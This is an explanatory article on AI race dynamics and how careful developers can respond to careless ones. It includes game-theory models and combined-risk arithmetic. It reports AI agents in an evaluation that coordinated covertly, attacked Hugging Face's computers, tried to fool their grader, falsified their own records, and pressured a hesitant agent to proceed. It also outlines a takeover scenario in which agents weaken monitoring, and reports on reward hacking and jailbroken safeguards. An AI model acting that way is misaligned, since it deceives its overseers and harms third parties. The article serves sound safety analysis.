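# Careless AI developers and existential risk: how a safety-focused organisation can respond

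## Careful and careless AI projects: the background

How to respond to careless AI developers is a question of strategy in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Many companies and research groups are trying to build very capable AI. If one of them takes too few precautions, the damage may reach far beyond its own staff and customers, and in the worst case may affect everyone, including developers who took great care. An organisation that believes this is in a difficult position because it has little influence over how other developers behave. A few people discussed the problem on mailing lists in the 2000s, and by late 2026 executives of the largest AI companies were raising it with governments.

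### What the worry is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some authors reserve the term for an AI that outdoes humans at any cognitive task, as Campos and Schiff do in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the charities and donors concerned with extreme AI risk. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

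A powerful AI system could escape human control because its developers do not write out its aims. They train it by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the aims it ends up with may differ from what they wanted in ways that no test has exposed. Whatever it pursues, it will usually get further if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and avoids having its aims changed. A system able to work this out has a reason to behave well under observation and resist correction later. If a weak system tried this, it would fail and its developers would notice and repair it, but a system that could outthink its overseers might succeed, and then nobody could repair it.

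According to Campos and Schiff, the researchers who first developed this argument also expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point, leaving people little time to solve alignment, which they saw as an extremely hard technical problem. The researchers' favourite comparison is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that went from playing Go poorly to playing well above the world champions in a few dozen hours of training. AlphaZero shows that such a jump can happen, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks. Campos and Schiff also record a standing criticism of this group, that only a minority of its members had a background in technical AI research.

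Some of the worry now rests on reported incidents as well as theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similar group, no better aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He competes with OpenAI and so has an interest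 in how the incident is seen, but he acknowledges in the essay that milder incidents of this kind have happened at Anthropic too.

### How the question arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to countering the risks in 2005, after its staff came to think that a superintelligence could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A few private donors funded it. Its closest academic ally was the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whose founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, popularised many of the two groups' ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). The people who feared AGI and the people who meant to build it knew each other from early on. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the Singularity Institute's lead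 donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind, now part of Google, was the first company to state AGI as its mission.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 post that grew out of an evening's discussion at a rationality workshop, states the strategic problem plainly. There was a lot of research into AGI, according to the post, but "very few AI researchers take safety seriously". If one of the others succeeded, the resulting AGI might become very powerful very quickly and threaten humanity. The post added that neither the Singularity Institute nor anyone else had the staff, expertise or money to produce much safety research or to change the habits of the field. It measured cost in years of a graduate student's work, at about $100,000 each. A participant in the discussion stressed that the post did not speak for the Institute. The proposed remedy,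 persuading researchers, met strong objections, but the description of the situation met fewer.

Yudkowsky's reply made the situation look worse. If a careless researcher close to building AGI sees the danger and gives up, the next closest carries on, and so on. Each researcher who quits gives careful people some more time, but they must then persuade the next one.

Other commenters doubted that the careless researcher existed. One found it hard to believe that somebody clever enough to build a world-changing AGI could be too dull to notice its dangers. Another argued that engineers sometimes fail, as with the Titanic, but mostly deliver when lives are at stake. The reply was that concern for safety and the ability to work safely are only loosely related. A project therefore counts as careless if its precautions fall short of what the risk requires, whatever the developer's intentions or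 concern for safety, and as careful if its precautions are sufficient.

Over the years people in this circle and outside it have proposed six main responses for a small group that takes the danger seriously:

- It can try to complete a safe AI before any careless project completes a dangerous one, which was the Singularity Institute's own plan.
- It can convince other AI researchers that the danger is real and teach them how to reduce it.
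- It can run a leading laboratory of its own, so that careful people are among those at the front, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to do.
- It can adopt good safety practices in public view and hope that rivals copy them.
- It can hold back from building or releasing dangerous systems, either alone or under a promise that others share.
- It can ask the public and governments to slow or stop development by law.

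A group can combine several of these responses, and Anthropic has tried at least three, but they conflict with one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that a company's example has more influence when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### The developers of December 2026

A frontier developer is a company or group building AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leaders are American, judging by publicly available models. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported scores from an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had changed its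 method in the preceding weeks, and the new tests set the Chinese models back slightly.

The top models score almost the same on this index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leading models tie at 62.

Most attempts to measure how far behind the pursuers are compare closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The leading Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind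 by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Any such figure therefore depends partly on the day of the count. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier open-weight models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The following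 table adds measurements of other abilities from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
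| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend. Tom's Hardware expects the gap between Chinese and Western models to widen, perhaps to nine months, because the United States has tightened access to advanced chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

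### Why a few months matter

A developer's lead over its nearest rival is the time it can spend on safety work without falling behind. Suppose a careful company could finish a dangerous model in January and its nearest careless rival could finish one in April. The careful company can spend up to three months on further tests, or on retraining a model that misbehaved, and still be first. If that work takes five months, the company must either skip some of it or let the rival finish first without having done any of it.

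Amodei applies this arithmetic to whole countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, since Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them. Qian takes this passage as a starting point in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, but the measured lead is only three to seven months. Even if every American company slowed down together, the lead alone would not allow a delay that long, so Amodei's plan ends with an attempt at coordination that includes China. A single company has even less room to slow down, because its nearest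 rival is another American company with a model about as good. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the resulting dilemma as whether to slow down and risk falling behind or press on and risk a loss of control.

Another difficulty is that nobody has settled how long a lead is long enough, and a country that doubts its lead will not use it to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it felt able to slow down, and got no clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet people kept talking about China catching up.

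The same gap also measures how long only a few people have a dangerous ability. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks entirely on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and the figures on safeguards are their own. Outside evidence of the model's abilities comes from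 Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, already published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic's caution gave defenders about five months, and it could not have given them more, because another developer determined when the ability spread.

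### Who the careful groups are now

In 2011 "a small group that takes the danger seriously" meant roughly the Singularity Institute and its associates. The description must now cover research nonprofits such as MIRI, independent evaluators such as METR that examine other organisations' models, and Anthropic, which is no longer small. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. CBS News called it the largest public offering in history in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). People disagree about whether the company still belongs in this group.

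Anthropic's founders tried to protect its purpose from its shareholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the arrangement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside investors cannot outvote them. The company still faces financial pressure from its spending commitments. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its third quarter. Anthropic has the cash to get through a short pause, but a long one would put those contracts in doubt.

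The effects of the six responses therefore depend on which group uses them. A nonprofit that trains no frontier models gives up nothing by holding back, and its restraint slows nobody down. It can call for a complete halt without risking revenue, and listeners have less reason to suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic can delay a model, show rivals a working safety practice or let outside inspectors in, and each of these affects frontier development. But Amodei acknowledges that the company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of seeking rules that favour it.

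## Can one careless project endanger everyone?

The argument that one careless project can endanger everyone has four premises:

1. A single powerful AI system outside its developer's control could harm everyone.
2. Careless projects are likelier than careful ones to build such a system.
3. Precautions take time, so careless projects are not slower than careful ones.
4. A careful project's success does not by itself stop the careless ones.

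If all four are true, a developer cannot protect anyone, including its own staff, just by being careful. Each of them has drawn serious objections.

### How much harm one system could do

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubted that any AI could wipe out humanity. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a way it could happen, and reports the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team could not rule out extinction through the deliberate use of several engineered diseases together, or of very strong greenhouse gases. But an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems,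 persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer concludes that AI could cause extinction only with great difficulty, and not by accident.

Vermeer's team asked only about extinction, which is one kind of existential risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish it from two others. One is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. An AI that disempowered people would not have to reach every isolated village, and it could keep human workers to maintain its machines, so two of Vermeer's four conditions are not needed for this outcome. However, the Sienickis insist that every step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs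 its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the others.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is evidence about the early steps. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and the investigators found small falsifications in about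 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. There was so much material that the investigators used AI agents to read most of it, though they described these agents as often unreliable.

Soon afterwards one of them, Ajeya Cotra, published a personal view, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the feared scenario, agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrive. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, within about six months.

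The July evidence supports only the first part of that route. The agents were not trying to hide from people for long or to gain lasting power, and OpenAI stopped them after it noticed. The rest of the route is a forecast about more capable successors. Together, the evidence and the forecast make serious harm from one system plausible, but they give no firm basis for estimating its probability.

### Concern and competence

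Careless projects are more likely to lose control, almost by definition. Containing tests properly, acting on early warnings and holding back a model that misbehaves all lower the risk even if they do not remove it, and some developers do more of this than others. This is the best answer to the objection that nobody may yet know which precautions a superintelligence would require, and that if no known method is good enough, every project is careless.

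Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, doubts that carelessness must end in disaster. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gave a roughly 50% chance that things go well if humanity stays reckless. Those odds would still make carelessness extremely dangerous, and he thinks people are taking far more risk than they should.

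Some developers sincerely worry about the danger but are still careless, because they lack the skill to deal with it. In the discussion of *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, Yudkowsky argued that showing concern is easy, because "you just put on a look of grave concern". A safe AI might need completely different technology from the design a researcher was about to finish, and the researcher might not be good enough to build the safe one.

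OpenAI is a useful case because its founders worried about careless developers. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026, he pointed out that it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant the team's observations were. Staff made some repairs and restarted the evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

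Bonta blames a lack of concern, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the result of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, which suggests a lack of skill across the industry. METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier signs, so they cannot settle the matter. OpenAI's precautions were inadequate either way, but the remedies differ. Penalties or persuasion may change a company that does not care enough, while one that cares but lacks the skill needs better methods and more time.

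One of the 2011 sceptics who expected anyone able to build an AGI to see the danger saw two possibilities. Either the Singularity Institute's staff were far more intelligent than other AGI researchers, and would therefore probably build the first AGI themselves, or building an AGI took much less insight than recognising its risks. The second possibility now looks more reasonable than it did then. Developers train their systems without fully understanding the result, and OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehave in May without grasping what it meant.

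Seeing the danger also does not always make people stop. Amodei has warned about it for years while building some of the most capable models in the world. Others are not convinced by the same evidence. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) say that the leaders of the French company Mistral consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Mistral is not a frontier developer, so a defender of the 2011 objection could answer that its leaders would change their minds as they got closer to the frontier.

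### How outsiders grade developers

The index is the best-known attempt to compare developers' precautions from outside. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, asked seven researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The graders used public documents and companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades. The table below gives some results from the July 2026 edition, where 4.0 is an A.

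| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
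| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The three developers with the best grades are among those with the most capable models, so by this measure the leaders are more careful than the developers behind them. But even the leaders did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. Reviewers called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the leading companies' reliance on examining a model's internal workings or reading its written reasoning, because finding a problem does not prevent it.

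There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the grades. The institute campaigns on the subject, and some of its reviewers run advocacy groups. Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less information about them, and their low scores may partly reflect secrecy. The scores also do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

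The July incident exposed another weakness in the institute's ranking. Reviewers had placed OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with many outside testers, but the attack happened during one of those evaluations. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack. However, the reviewers had also advised OpenAI to examine the risks of using its models internally before it used them widely within the company, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal one.

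Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published a comparison that included reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by exploiting a loophole without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's two best-known models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet two other Google models resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any rival. Differences this large show that a developer's choices matter. But the comparison covered released models, and the model that led the July attack was running with reduced safeguards and was never meant for release by OpenAI.

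### Whether careless projects are faster

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2011 discussion, expected commercial and military competition to force large trade-offs between safety and speed. Reckless projects, and those that deceived themselves about how careful they were, would then be more likely to finish first. He also asked why a group able to build a powerful AI would refuse precautions that turned out to be easy. The trade-off therefore matters most for precautions that take a lot of time or money, such as months of extra testing.

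One objection is that carelessness also slows developers down. After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed training its most advanced systems, and now faces a lawsuit. The misbehaviour itself was wasted effort, as OpenAI found that the agents' efforts against Hugging Face had not improved their scores at all, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around. A developer whose agents stay on task gets more useful work out of the same computers, so some safety work makes up for the time it takes.

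These losses weaken the premise but don't overturn it. A careless developer suffers them only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed, and a lucky one may avoid them altogether. Two weeks is also short compared with the three-to-seven-month lead of closed models over open-weight ones. A developer weighing the risk of an accident will leave out most of the harm to other people unless a court or a regulator makes it pay, which is one reason competing developers cut precautions.

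### What several projects add up to

Suppose that five projects each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Each has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance that all five avoid it is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.9⁵, which is about 59%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remaining 41%. In general, for projects with risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, it is

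1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If one of the five projects becomes ten times safer, the total risk falls only to about 35%, because the other four are as dangerous as before. If instead a new project with a risk of just 1% joins the original five, the total rises to about 41.5%, because the newcomer adds a small risk and removes none. On this arithmetic, a safety-focused organisation that starts its own laboratory slightly increases the total risk unless it changes what the others do.

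| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five projects, each at 10% | 41.0% |
| One of the five falls to 1% | 35.0% |
| All five fall to 1% | 4.9% |
| A sixth project joins at 1%, and the others stay at 10% | 41.5% |
| A sixth joins at 1%, and the others fall to 9% | 38.2% |
| A sixth joins at 1%, and the others rise to 11% | 44.7% |

The newcomer needs very little influence on its rivals to justify itself. If it lowers each rival's risk from 10% to just under 9.8%, by setting an example or sharing a method, the total risk is lower than it would be without the newcomer. But if it speeds up the race and raises each rival's risk by even a fraction of a point, it adds more to the total than its own 1% risk would alone. The debate over safety-focused laboratories is therefore mostly about their effect on other developers.

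The same formula applies to a careful leader with one careless follower. If the leader's risk is 1% and the follower's is 10%, the total is 10.9%. Even if the leader eliminated its own risk, the total would still be 10%. But the leader can use the months before the follower catches up to lower the risk from the follower, by defending likely targets, giving away a safety method or persuading a government to act. It may have only a few months, and its own progress can shorten that time if the follower copies its published work or steals its model.

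All these figures are invented for illustration, and the assumption that failures are independent is doubtful. The milder incidents that Amodei acknowledged at Anthropic and elsewhere suggest that developers share weaknesses. Developers use similar training methods, and some distil their rivals' models. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on shared models and infrastructure.

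In the extreme case, all five projects use the same safety method, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes them all fail. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10% rather than 41%, because either all five projects fail or none does. A sixth project using the same method would not increase the risk. Improving only one project would not reduce it, since the other four would still fail together. But if somebody cut the chance of the shared flaw to 1% and gave every project the improved method, the chance of a catastrophe would also fall to 1%.

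Uncertainty about how hard alignment is creates a milder kind of dependence between projects. Suppose there are five projects and an even chance that alignment is easy, so that none fails, or hard, so that each has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. Each project's risk is 10% on average, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34%. If no two projects could fail together, it would be 50%. For the same individual risks, the more the projects' failures have in common, the lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the more a careful developer achieves by sharing its safety work instead of keeping it to itself.

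A survivable failure at one project can also make the others safer. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Cotra is not sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late, because later groups of agents may hide their tracks better and companies may cover up what they find.

### Whether careful developers' AI could defend everyone

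A careful project's AI might protect people from the careless projects' AI, even if the careful project does not stop the others. A system that finds and repairs security holes leaves fewer for a rogue system to use. A misaligned AI would also find it harder to make money or win allies if there were many equally capable AIs that people could trust. In the example above, if one project with a 1% risk finishes first and its AI halves the risk from each of the other four, the total risk falls from 35% to about 19%.

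OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hold a version of this view. They wrote that the future is safer if many people hold power and help build "resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from disasters caused by AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes their comparison with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving.

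The comparison with cars works well for harms that society can absorb and learn from. Most crashes hurt a few people, and engineers can study them and improve the next car. The comparison fails for a catastrophe that nobody can recover from, because there would be no chance to learn. Spreading powerful AI widely also increases the number of projects and users that could cause such a catastrophe, so it improves safety only if the added defence outweighs the added risk.

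AI systems used for defence may have the same faults as those they defend against. OpenAI reported that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case an agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, and another agent then pressed it to go ahead. If a careful developer's AI could be persuaded in the same way, a careless developer's system might recruit it. Nobody has tested this between rival companies' most capable systems in a real emergency, but the July incident is a reason to test whether defending systems resist such persuasion before relying on them.

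Defence also takes time, and the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had only about five months. A careful developer can offer this kind of protection only if it is ahead, so it must split its lead time between making its own system safe and protecting everyone else from the next one.

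## Why competition leads developers to cut precautions

The safety tax is the time, money or capability that a developer gives up to make its system safe. A developer without rivals can accept this tax and finish later. In a race, a developer that accepts it may lose to one that does not, so each has a reason to cut precautions because the others may be cutting theirs. This race to the bottom can happen even when all the developers know the danger and would like to avoid it. Researchers have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and more recently by having people and language models play the games.

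### Two teams and a lead

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because the race ends when somebody wins.

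A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what the gamble is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore undercuts the leader if

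s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader anticipates this and lowers its own safety to s = Δ/e, the level at which the follower has nothing to gain from undercutting it. If the lead Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can keep complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only by cutting its safety below 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it at best. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety. The leader would still win, and the result would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower, instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

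The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads and enmities.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Close races are the most dangerous, and the leading models of December 2026 score almost the same. Hostility between teams matters as much as the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success, but people do sometimes reason that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that the same reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

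The e in the formula is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their payoffs also imply that a leader that did not mind who succeeded would still end up at a safety of 0.4. At each step it could either win with slightly less safety or let the follower win with even less, so it would choose to win. If this leader could instead bind itself to complete safety whatever the follower did, the follower would win with a safety just below 0.8, since cutting further would only add risk. In this example, the leader's refusal to compete would reduce the chance of disaster from 60% to about 20%. For this to happen, the follower must be able to take precautions worth 0.8, and a project that is careless for lack of skill may not be.

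Another way to lower the risk is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give a large share of any extraordinary AI profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so the loser has less to envy. Suppose firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and w measures how much they mind the money going to those causes, on the same scale as enmity e. Enmity then effectively falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw). With half the prize pledged and w = 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.28. The leader in the example then chooses a safety of 0.72, and the risk drops from 60% to 28%. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. But their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and a firm that had just built a transformative AI might be powerful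 enough to break its promise.

### More teams, and teams that know more

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled races with more than two teams and with different amounts of information. They assumed that teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, teams hardly differ in capability, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to take no precautions.

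The next table applies their formulas with μ = 2. "Nobody knows" means that teams don't know even their own capability, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
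| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams add risk for two reasons. When nobody knows the standings, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, so it loses little by cutting them. When everyone knows the standings, the top two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams competing alone would be, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

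Information adds risk because a leader often learns that a rival is close behind and cuts precautions to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins unless all the others are weak too. Adding teams can then lower the risk instead of raising it. With μ = 5, an enmity of 0.5 and private information, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five is less likely to be weak. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because all teams then take the same precautions and none can react to a close race.

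Public rankings of AI systems give today's developers the kind of information that raises the risk in this model. Secrecy is a difficult remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can interfere with building the trust rivals need to reach any agreement. They preferred merging teams to reduce their number, sharing discoveries or adopting common aims to reduce enmity, and steering research towards designs in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

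### Copying whoever succeeds

The teams in these models calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, and uses evolutionary game theory to follow which habits spread. The race takes many rounds, and in each one a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them, which is free and faster. Developers earn a small income from the market each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains, and the probability rises with the share of rounds in which it skipped them. In any round it may also be caught and earn nothing, which represents a simple form of regulation.

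The main result can be worked out by hand for a race in which the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round. Let v be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and p the chance that an always-unsafe developer suffers a setback. Two safe rivals share the prize, as do two unsafe rivals, but the unsafe pair reaches it v times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p. The unsafe pair therefore earns v(1 − p) times as much per round, so developers as a group do better with safety if v(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/v. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safety when the risk of a setback is above about 33%.

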